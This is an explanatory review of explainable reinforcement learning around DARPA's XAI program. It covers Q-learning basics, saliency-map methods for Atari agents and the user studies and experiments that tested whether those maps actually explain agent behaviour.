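# Explaining reinforcement learning agents to people: methods and user studies from the era of DARPA's XAI program

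## What needs explaining in a learned policy, and what DARPA asked for

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to make trained agents understandable to people. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. In most systems of interest, the policy is a neural network, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading its weights. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) write in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that nobody can directly understand how a reasonably complex agent of this sort gets from observations to actions.

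DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a program on explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021, and learned policies were one of its two subjects. Much of the early evidence on how people use explanations of RL agents comes from that program and from independent groups working in the same years. An explanation can be accurate and pleasant to read without helping its user predict what the agent will do, how well it will do it, or when it will fail, so researchers have to test it on people to find out whether it helps.

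### The parts of an RL problem

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a strategy game small enough to show every part of an RL problem. The map has four quadrants, which hold objects such as enemy tanks, forts and towns. Each turn, the agent must attack one quadrant. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. On the first turn participants saw, the agent attacked the second quadrant and scored 121 points, 21 for the damage and 100 for destroying the target. After destroying a target, the agent moves to a new map with its remaining health.

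The state is the information the agent has when it acts, here the objects on the map and their health. The action is the choice of quadrant, and the reward is the points the agent receives immediately afterward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal definition, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the whole game.

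Most methods give later points less weight than immediate ones by multiplying a reward one turn away by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two turns away by γ², and so on. Anderson and colleagues set γ to 0.9. As an invented example, suppose the agent is low on health and has two sensible targets. Attacking the big fort brings 100 points now, but return fire destroys the agent and the game ends. Attacking the small fort brings 20 points now and leaves the agent able to earn 70 on the next turn and 50 on the turn after that.

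- Big fort: 100
- Small fort: 20 + 0.9 × 70 + 0.81 × 50 = 123.5

These totals are Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will receive if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. This agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it attacks the small fort. If γ were 0.5, attacking the small fort would have a Q-value of only 67.5, and the agent would attack the big one instead.

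Nobody hands the agent these figures. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent corrects its estimate after every turn:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values the small fort at 100. It attacks, receives 20, and reaches a state whose best action it values at 115. The updated target is 20 + 0.9 × 115 = 123.5, and with α at 0.1 the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way there, to 102.35. Many such corrections bring the estimate close to the right figure. Anderson and colleagues trained their agent for 30,000 games with a closely related method.

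An agent of this kind is model-free. It stores the figure 123.5 but not the 70 and the 50 that went into it, so it has no plan that a researcher could print out. A model-based agent also predicts what its actions will lead to and uses those predictions to plan, so its plans are only as good as its predictions. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha wrote that people can inspect a model-based agent's plans, but that model-free methods are simpler and eventually perform better.

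### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classification

DARPA's stock example of an explained classification was a photograph of a cat. In Gunning's (2017) slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an ordinary system labels the photograph "cat" with a probability of 0.93, and an explainable one adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. The user can check all of this evidence in the picture.

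The current map doesn't explain why the agent passes up 100 points for 20. The agent does so because of attacks that may happen two turns later, so a viewer who sees only the current turn will probably take the move for a mistake. Showing the two Q-values helps a little, since they indicate which action the agent prefers and by how much. But as Anderson and colleagues point out, a single number per action doesn't show the gains and losses that went into it.

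A user who asks why the agent did not attack the big fort raises a further problem, because the answer concerns events that never happened. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, argue that the policy alone cannot answer this question. The policy gives the action for a state, but the answer requires some account of how actions change the world, which a model-free agent lacks.

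An agent also makes many decisions that affect what happens next. Each action helps determine the agent's next state, whereas a classifier's output for one image does not change the next image, and a game can contain thousands of actions. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 10²⁶ possible actions in StarCraft II, the commercial strategy game that several teams in the DARPA program used. They also cite studies in which different people watching such games noticed quite different decisions, which is one reason they built a game with four choices.

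Watching the agent for longer does not settle the matter either. For *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Sam Greydanus and colleagues at Oregon State University trained some agents on Atari screens with an added strip of pixels that encoded the move an expert would make. Other agents saw random values in the strip and had to rely on the game itself. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their play. An agent that reads its moves off the strip would presumably fail once the strip was removed, and a user could not have predicted this from its record.

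This is the most serious difficulty, because people will mostly rely on an agent in situations that nobody has yet seen it face. The agent in the four-quadrant game tended to go on suicide missions when its health ran low. Someone who had studied it only when its health was high would have had little reason to expect that.

Researchers distinguish local explanations, which account for one decision, such as the attack on the small fort, from global explanations, which describe the policy as a whole. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, adds an intermediate type, which explains a particular sequence of interactions between agent and environment. Local explanations are easier to check against events, but they leave the user to generalize from a handful of cases. Global explanations address the user's problem more directly but must leave out most of the policy.

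### Mental models and the prediction task

An explanation of any scope works by changing what a person understands. Psychologists call that understanding a mental model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues wrote as the DARPA program's psychology team, defines it for this setting as basically a user's understanding of the AI system. Anderson and colleagues add that a good mental model lets a person understand what the system does, and a very good one lets the person predict what it will do. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long literature review, also includes knowledge of the system's limits, which may matter most to an operator.

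Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good and satisfying explanations give users a good mental model, which in turn leads to better performance and to trust that fits what the system can do. They propose measuring each step separately. This matters because they define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. A high satisfaction rating is therefore weak evidence that users can predict the agent's next move.

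Hoffman and colleagues list about eleven methods for eliciting a person's mental model, from interviews and thinking aloud to drawing diagrams. One of these, the prediction task, recurs in nearly all research on explaining agents. The researcher shows people a test case, asks what the system will do, and then asks why they think so. Hoffman and colleagues recommend it as a quick way to learn about a mental model, provided that participants also rate their confidence and justify their answers, and that the researcher has a clear reason for choosing those cases. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* applies the idea to a self-driving car. Participants predict the car's actions before and after they receive an explanation, and the scoring accounts for their confidence. Researchers can also ask people to predict how well an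 agent will perform or what goal it pursues. The choice affects what a result means, because a person's score on one test of understanding may not match their score on another.

### The autonomy challenge

DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website for the program's software toolkit. It published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the following August. The call named two challenge areas. The first, data analytics, covered classifiers that flag items for an intelligence analyst. The second, autonomy, covered RL, and DARPA asked for explanations of the decision policies of a simulated autonomous system, such as an unmanned aircraft.

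The intended user in the autonomy area was a test pilot or operator who has to decide how and when to use a new system on future missions. DARPA said this person would need explanations because operating conditions often differ from the design specifications, and people find uses for a system that its designers never planned. A record of success in the original conditions is not enough to decide whether to send the system somewhere new. For the same reason, DARPA was most interested in high-level decisions that mean something to the person managing the mission, and much less interested in low-level motor control.

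*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides presented to prospective bidders, describes a system that learns policies for simulated missions. The system explains its behavior in an after-action review, the military practice of going over a mission once it has ended, and the operator then decides which future tasks to delegate to it. The slides also list six questions that users of current systems could not answer. Two call for local explanations: why the system took a particular action, and why it didn't choose an alternative. Three call for something closer to a global explanation: when the system does well, when it goes wrong, and how a user can tell whether to rely on it. The sixth is how to correct a mistake.

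DARPA ranked the corresponding abilities from most basic to most difficult: explaining individual decisions, describing the model's strengths and weaknesses, and correcting mistakes. It conceded that the last would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the day and marked it "extra credit".

Bidders had to say how they would measure whether their explanations worked. DARPA expected automated checks that developers could run at any time, online studies perhaps monthly, and more intensive trials with people once a year. Gunning and Aha later wrote that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness has to be judged by how it helps human users. One of the measures was how well users could predict the system's decisions in new situations.

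Their design for the first evaluations had four conditions. Some participants would use the explainable system with its explanations, some without them, and some with only part of them, so that researchers could see which part helped. A fourth group would use a state-of-the-art system that offered no explanations. Comparing against this group guards against a team making its agent easier to explain by making it worse. According to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the program's user studies across both challenge areas had involved about 12,700 people by 2021. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the other 10,800 worked through it unsupervised.

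DARPA had planned for the teams to spend 18 months on their own test problems and then 30 months on common problems defined by a government evaluator, a role that went to the Naval Research Laboratory. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were describing the second phase as a series of evaluations on problems that the developers and the evaluator chose together. The teams' published studies use different games, agents and questions, so it is hard to rank their explanation methods.

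### Who did the work

Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and six of them worked on autonomy. Oregon State, PARC (the Palo Alto Research Center) and Carnegie Mellon worked only on autonomy, while the other three also worked on data analytics. The descriptions below follow Gunning's 2017 slides and the 2019 article by Gunning and Aha.

| Team | Approach to explanation | Agents and test problems |
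|---|---|---|
| Oregon State University | Visual and verbal explanations for acceptance testing by test pilots | Strategy games on a custom-built engine; StarCraft II |
| PARC, with Carnegie Mellon, West Point and others | A cognitive model that links the learned policy to terms people use | Simulated unmanned aircraft |
| Carnegie Mellon University, with Stanford | New RL methods that are easier to explain, and explanations of existing black-box agents | Atari games, service robots, the electrical grid, educational software |
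| Charles River Analytics, with the University of Massachusetts and Brown | Causal models learned by experimenting on the trained agent | The Atari game Amidar, then StarCraft II |
| University of California, Berkeley, with Boston University and others | Explanations drawn from the network itself or fitted to the user's beliefs | Driving simulators; StarCraft II |
| University of California, Los Angeles, with Oregon State and Michigan State | Explanations in terms of composition, cause and utility | Robots in virtual reality; driving games |

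Oregon State's team did a large share of the research with human participants. It produced the saliency maps for Atari agents, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output, and ran the experiment on reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into named types of reward. It also built Tug of War, a simplified relative of StarCraft II, in which people used a structured after-action review to search for flaws in an agent's reasoning. Frandzel (2022) reports in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* that DARPA granted the team $7.1 million over four years, and that the review results led the agency to extend the funding for another year.

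PARC's project led to the studies of simulated drones. Berkeley's project included work on summarizing a policy through its critical states, the situations in which the choice of action matters most. Charles River developed causal explanations for StarCraft II, and its partner David Jensen at the University of Massachusetts led a group that tested saliency maps by making changes to the game the agent was playing.

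Some influential work of the period was done outside the program, with other funding. Madumal and colleagues at the University of Melbourne built a causal model of a StarCraft II agent and tested it with 120 people. They wrote that explanation for model-free RL was "hardly explored" compared with the burst of research on supervised learning, which is used to train classifiers.

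## Saliency maps for Atari agents

A saliency map is an overlay that marks what most affects an agent's output. Each map is a local explanation, covering one frame of a game, and a sequence of maps makes a video that people can watch alongside the game. Researchers had made such maps for game-playing agents before 2017, but the results were hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, from Oregon State, introduced a clearer method, used it to interpret several trained agents, and tried it on a group of students. Later researchers have reused and criticized the method.

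### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Each Oregon State agent is a single neural network with two kinds of output. The first is a set of logits, which are raw scores for the available actions. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so an action with a higher logit is more probable. The second is the value estimate, a prediction of the total future reward the agent will receive from the current state if it follows its policy. Unlike a Q-value, which applies to a single action, the value estimate applies to the state as a whole.

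To make a map of one frame, Greydanus and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on the frame and record the logits.
2. Pick a location and blur the picture around it.
3. Run the network again on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were, and record the new logits.
4. Score the location by half the sum of the squared changes in the logits.
5. Move to the next location and repeat.

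The blur in step 2 mixes the original frame, I, with a blurred copy, A. A mask, M, is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades to 0 around it, and each pixel of the altered frame is I × (1 − M) + A × M. The mask fades over roughly five pixels. In Pong, blurring the ball gives the network less exact information about where the ball is. The frames measure 80 by 80 pixels, and the researchers score only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 extra runs per frame instead of 6,400. They then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen and add it to the picture as a color.

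Suppose an agent has three actions, and blurring one patch changes its logits from (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) to (1.2, 0.9, −1.0).

| Action | Original logit | Logit after the blur | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Stay | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.00 |

The squared changes add up to 0.80, so the patch scores 0.40. The blur lowers the probability of moving left from 79% to 54%. Left is still the most probable action, so a patch can score high even when blurring it would not change the agent's move.

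The score also doesn't show the direction of the change. If the blur had changed the logits to (2.8, 0.1, −1.0) instead, the probability of moving left would have risen to 92%, and the patch would still have scored 0.40. If the blur had raised all three logits by 0.5, the score would have been 0.375, although the probabilities would not have changed. A viewer can therefore infer from a bright patch that blurring it changed the logits, but not which action the patch favored, or whether it favored one. The researchers used logits because maps made from the probabilities were less sharp.

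A second map scores each patch by half the squared change in the value estimate. If the same blur lowered the estimate from 3.0 to 2.4, the patch would score 0.18 on this map. The two maps can look quite different, because an object may affect the agent's expected future reward without affecting its next move. Most of the paper's pictures show the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

Earlier maps of RL agents relied on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each pixel changes slightly. A computer can find it for all pixels at once, which takes much less computation than rerunning the network hundreds of times. But the change in the picture that moves the output fastest is often a scatter of tiny adjustments that would never occur in the game, and a map of them can be hard to interpret. Covering a patch with a gray square avoids this problem but adds edges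 and a color that the network may react to. Blurring the patch removes detail while adding little. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesized that their maps are easier to read because each score measures the response to a local change that makes visual sense, and they supported this with side-by-side pictures.

### What the researchers read from the maps

The team trained agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout for 40 million frames each, until they played well above human level. It then made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noted whatever stood out.

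The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The saliency maps showed that, as the ball approached, the policy was sensitive to the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. After the shot, the saliency centered on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that exploits the game's predictability, and that it had overfit to this one opponent. From ordinary video, they had previously thought that the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

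The map alone does not establish that the agent had overfit to its opponent. The method blurs only the current frame, and these agents have a memory that still carries information about the ball from earlier frames. The ball could therefore get a low score either because the agent ignores it or because the agent has already registered where it is going. Testing for overfitting would require changing the opponent. The paper reports no such trial, though David Jensen's group later tested other interpretations of saliency maps by altering the game.

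In Space Invaders, the researchers could not tell from ordinary video whether the agent was firing into dense clusters of aliens or aiming at individual ones. The policy map would highlight one alien, the agent would shoot at it, and the value map would highlight the same alien just before the reward arrived. They took this as evidence that the agent was aiming. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces around above the wall and scores quickly. The tunnel site became salient on the value map within a single frame and stayed salient until the tunnel was finished, though the researchers had expected it to stand out from early in the game.

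Maps made during training showed how these habits developed. Early on, saliency was spread over the screen. Partly trained Space Invaders agents seemed to fire upward without aiming, and their maps highlighted the shield in front of the ship.

The team also looked at games in which its agents played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents were sensitive to the corridors, whose appearance changes as Ms. Pac-Man eats the dots, but not to the ghosts or to Ms. Pac-Man herself. The researchers then checked the reward and found that being caught by a ghost brought a reward of zero instead of a penalty. This is a stronger example than the kill shot because the map led to a fact about the training that anyone could check. An Enduro agent, which should have been avoiding other cars, was most sensitive to the distant mountains.

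In another experiment, the researchers shrank the agent's memory signals by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. The researchers cautioned that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### The planted hints and the 31 students

Because the team had planted the hints, it knew what the maps should show. In all three games, saliency fell on the strip for agents that could read the expert's move from it, which clearly distinguished them from the control agents, whose strip held random values. This is the paper's best evidence that the method can detect a policy that succeeds for the wrong reason. The test was fairly easy, though, because the strip is separate from the game and has no other purpose. An agent that reacts to the right object in the wrong way would not stand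 out like this.

To see whether non-experts could use the maps, the researchers surveyed 31 Oregon State students. The students first watched plain videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on the hints and one control. They then answered multiple-choice questions, including one about which agent had the more robust strategy. Afterward, they watched the same videos with saliency added and answered again.

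| Answer | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that relied on the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

In a group this small, the rise from 35.5% to 58.1% means that the number of students choosing the control agent went from 11 to 18. Many said they switched because the other agent was looking at "the green dots". The researchers asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the hint-reading agent, 67.7% of students named the ball after the plain video, and the same share named the hint pixels after seeing the maps.

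The students clearly noticed what the maps highlighted, and many drew a sensible conclusion from it, though 13 of the 31 still did not pick the control agent. All of them saw the plain videos first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of a second viewing, or from the suggestion created by repeating a question after showing something new. No student had to predict an action or say how either agent would play without the strip. Judging which strategy is more robust comes close to predicting failure, but the students were comparing two agents, and the map highlighted a flaw in one of them.

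### Object saliency and a prediction task

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, did ask people to predict an agent's actions. Most of the team worked at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, and the paper credits grants other than Carnegie Mellon's DARPA award. Its method works on whole objects instead of patches. Software finds the ghosts, pellets and other items on a Ms. Pac-Man screen, paints over one of them with the background color, and recalculates the Q-value of the action the agent chose:

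w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Suppose the agent values moving right at 50. Removing one pellet lowers that value to 44, so the pellet gets +6. Removing one ghost instead raises it from 50 to 58, so the ghost gets −8. The sign shows whether an object makes the move more or less attractive, which the Oregon State score cannot show. The maps give each object a single shade based on its score.

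Forty participants did two tasks. In the first, they watched a five-second clip twice and then judged whether three saliency frames came from it. The mismatched frames showed Ms. Pac-Man in the same part of the maze but making different moves, so participants could not tell from her position alone. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. The maps evidently carried some information that people could connect to the game, but not much.

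The second was a prediction task. Each of ten clips stopped just before an important move. Half of the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the three matching object maps. Both groups predicted which way Ms. Pac-Man would go. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

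Maps and plain screenshots thus helped about equally. However, the map group did not see the screenshots, and its pictures did not show the maze walls or what the objects were. A real user would have both maps and screenshots, but the study did not test that condition. With 20 people in each group, it could also have missed a real difference of about five points. The researchers suspected that participants had received too little training with the maps.

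The results also varied widely between scenes. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left toward a cherry or continue down toward some pellets. The agent continued down, as 60% of the map group predicted, while 75% of the screenshot group predicted that it would go for the cherry, as a human player might. Perhaps maps help most where an agent's priorities differ from a person's, since people can already predict the other cases by common sense. But the evidence for this is thin. The groups differed noticeably on only three of the ten scenes, and the screenshot group did better on one of those. None of the three differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons.

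### Separating the chosen action from the rest

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found a weakness that the two methods share. Their example is a chess position in which White traps two Black pieces with a bishop. White's queen has no part in the maneuver, but removing it makes every move worse for White. Both methods therefore mark the queen as important, although it doesn't help explain why the program moved the bishop.

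Their own score, SARFA, has two parts. The first, Δp, is how much hiding or removing a feature lowers the softmax probability of the chosen action. In the earlier example it is 0.79 − 0.54, or 0.25. If all three logits rise by the same amount, Δp is zero. The second part, K, equals 1 / (1 + D), where D measures how much the probabilities of the other actions shift relative to one another. SARFA combines the two as 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either part is low. A feature therefore scores high only if hiding it makes the chosen action less likely and leaves the relative probabilities of the other actions mostly unchanged. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) later provided numerical support for the criticism of scores that add up changes over all actions.

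Puri and colleagues tested the saliency maps with 40 fairly strong chess players, who solved puzzles with or without them. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that plays the correct move in these puzzles, so a player who solved a puzzle had in effect predicted Stockfish's move.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
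| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' score | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' score | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

Players did worse with either of the older kinds of map than with no map. The paper's text describes the maps based on Iyer and colleagues' score as slightly better than no map, but its figures contradict this. Puri's team had to adapt both methods to chess, so the table is not a fair test of how they perform on Atari games. It does suggest that a map highlighting the wrong things can mislead people who would have done well without it.

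SARFA's advantage in chess puzzles may not extend to other questions about an agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. With SARFA maps, they were right 22.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### How researchers use saliency now

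In much recent work, researchers read saliency maps themselves to compare agents or network designs. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, applied the Oregon State method to simulated arms that must reach a very small target. Their new agent's saliency was tightly concentrated on the target, while that of its competitors was more diffuse. They judged this by looking at the maps, much as Greydanus and colleagues had. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with tampered images, uses numerical measures on a similar task, including the share of saliency that falls inside the target region.

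Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed the numerical approach furthest. They added up the saliency on all the pixels of an object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averaged it over 50 labeled inputs. This gave each agent a profile of how much its network relied on each object. Because the inputs stayed the same throughout training, any change in the profile had to come from the network. Their main saliency method passes credit for the network's output back through the layers to the pixels. They repeated the main Atari results with gradients and with an adapted version of the Oregon State blur.

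They trained agents on Breakout with four common algorithms. Early in training, before their scores improved much, all of the agents came to rely less on the bricks and more on the ball and paddle. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. Scores alone would not have shown this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points.

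The researchers then changed the color of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. None of the agents relied much on the score display or the wall, and changing these made no measurable difference to any of them. The profiles had therefore correctly indicated which agents would fail and under what change. Part of the cause was that DQN and QR-DQN store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Agents with a smaller store relied less on the bricks. A smaller store also made DQN agents more robust to the new colors, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

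A version of Pong with a second, worthless ball gave a similar result. The agents' saliency fell mostly on the ball that earned points, but some remained on the other. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the two, it usually went for the ball that earned points but sometimes chose the worthless one.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press colored buttons, and the network relied heavily on data about the arm's position and little on visual input about the buttons. The researchers suspected that it had memorized where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons did rely more on visual input. But they scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the others, so they had hardly learned the task, which may partly explain the difference in saliency.

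The results still depend on the choice of saliency method. In the custom Pong games, the gradient methods and the blur placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background. Beylier and colleagues preferred their main method partly because it placed more on the objects, but that does not necessarily make its maps more accurate. Researchers also have to decide in advance which objects to count. A profile built from objects leaves out relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle, and it leaves out the ball's speed. Both matter a good deal in Pong.

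## Checking saliency maps against a changed game

People who look at a saliency map usually conclude that the agent is watching an enemy or aiming at a gap in the bricks, not just that certain pixels affect the network's output. Such a claim about an object in the game implies that changing the object would change what the agent does. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested several of these claims by changing the game. Jensen's group was one of Charles River Analytics' university partners.

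### Forty-six claims and three tests

The researchers first looked at how others used saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behavior. These papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the salient area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 of which went on to explain the agent's behavior. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

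In one of those three, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it.

Eight of the 46 claims came from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, including that the Pong agent had overfit to its opponent and that the Space Invaders agent was aiming. The planted hints in that paper tested the method on agents with a known flaw, but they did not test the researchers' claims about ordinary agents.

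Some claims could not be tested. Atrey and colleagues cite a statement that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show this to be false. They recommend that claims always state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behavior results. In Breakout, for example, one such claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to hit the ball there. If this is right, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be salient too.

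### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

Saliency methods alter the image the agent sees without changing the state of the game. Blurring a patch or painting over a ghost produces a screen that the game would never draw, so the network's response to it may not mean much. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state, such as the position of the bricks, and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can set the underlying variables.

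They used A2C to train agents on Breakout and Amidar. For each altered state, they made gradient maps, maps with the Oregon State blur, and object maps of the kind Iyer's team introduced.

One test in Breakout shifted the wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about equally salient. But it became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, and neither did mirroring the whole scene. The tunnel's salience in the original map therefore depended partly on its position.

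Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player walks around a grid and earns points the first time it covers each line segment, and touching one of the five enemies ends the episode. The maps nearly always marked the player, as one would expect, but they often marked the score display just as strongly. Since the game runs the same way every time, the agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorized route. The researchers tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

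- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

In 50 runs of each changed game, the agent earned less than usual, typically because it died early, and how much less depended on the change. But the saliency of the score display varied over time in almost the same way in every condition. On the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Even at 0.27, one accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. The correlations were similarly weak for gradient maps (0.26 to 0.29) and close to zero for blur maps (−0.10 to −0.02).

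Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four object-map correlations was statistically significant, but the figures in their appendix show that three were. The discrepancy matters little, because with about a thousand time steps even a weak correlation can be significant.

The result supports saliency maps more than the researchers' discussion suggests. The maps drew attention to the score display, which few people would have expected to matter, and altering the display did hurt the agent's performance. But a viewer could not learn from the maps how the agent used the score, or which changes would hurt its performance most.

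In the last case, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. The correlation was −0.28 for one enemy, which is consistent with the claim, but 0.12 for another. When the researchers moved enemies closer to the player or farther away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant.

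The blur maps were a partial exception. In ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, all significant, although Atrey and colleagues describe the results as showing no correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant effect, a small one (−0.13). Someone who noticed the pattern while watching ordinary play would have been right that it existed but mostly wrong to think nearness caused it. The game repeats itself so exactly that an enemy's nearness presumably coincides with many other things.

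### Are the maps only exploratory?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but someone has to test it by other means before relying on it.

A viewer cannot tell from a saliency map whether an agent aims at tunnels anywhere in the wall or only in the part where it has met them before. An agent that has only met tunnels in one part may have learned to aim at those, and its map of an ordinary frame could be accurate. Altered games may then be an unfair test of the map, but the correct claim would be the narrower one, that the agent aims at tunnels in that part of the wall. DARPA's intended user needs to know which claim is true because they have to decide whether to send a system somewhere new.

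The evidence is also narrow. The researchers tested two games and one training algorithm, and they chose their hypotheses after watching for behavior that looked atypical, interesting or popular. In Breakout they measured only saliency, so the agent may have kept hitting the ball toward the moved tunnel even though the saliency map had changed. Their experiments show that plausible claims based on saliency can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

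The best evidence in defense of saliency maps comes from Beylier and colleagues, whose saliency profiles matched which Breakout agents failed when the bricks changed color. They cite the finding that researchers had tested only 7% of claims, and they designed their procedure to avoid that problem. It requires numerical measures of saliency, comparisons between agents trained under different conditions, and tests of behavior. In the Pong game with two balls, they also swapped the balls' colors and found that the agents kept their preferences, so the agents were not choosing by color. Yet Beylier and colleagues accept that a saliency profile alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature. They and the critics agree that a claim needs an experiment, and disagree mainly about how useful the maps are in deciding which experiment to run.

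Even a map that marks all the right objects can mislead people. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles. But the game's built-in opponent always moves toward the height of the ball, and the agents had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moves makes them play worse. The maps correctly show that the opponent's paddle matters, but a viewer would probably assume that the agents were watching it to see what the opponent was doing, and would not expect this failure.

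### Whether a map matches the network

Huber and colleagues object that Atrey's approach relies on people inspecting maps by eye, both to form and to check a hypothesis. They instead measured fidelity, or how well the pixels a map marks match those that affect the agent's output. User studies cannot establish fidelity, because people may just prefer maps that look convincing.

They compared the Oregon State blur and SARFA, the score that isolates the chosen action, with three methods from image classification. Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time with a plain color. RISE covers many random parts of the image and combines the results. LIME divides the image into segments, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model to the network's responses. They tested the methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states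 from each game.

As a sanity check, they first replaced the weights in the network's output layer with random numbers and made a new map, then did the same to each layer in turn, back to the input. A map that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the network learned. Most of the methods passed, but the Oregon State maps changed relatively little when the output layer was random, even though that layer affects the agent's choice most directly. Using black circles instead of blur made no real difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes over all actions, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights.

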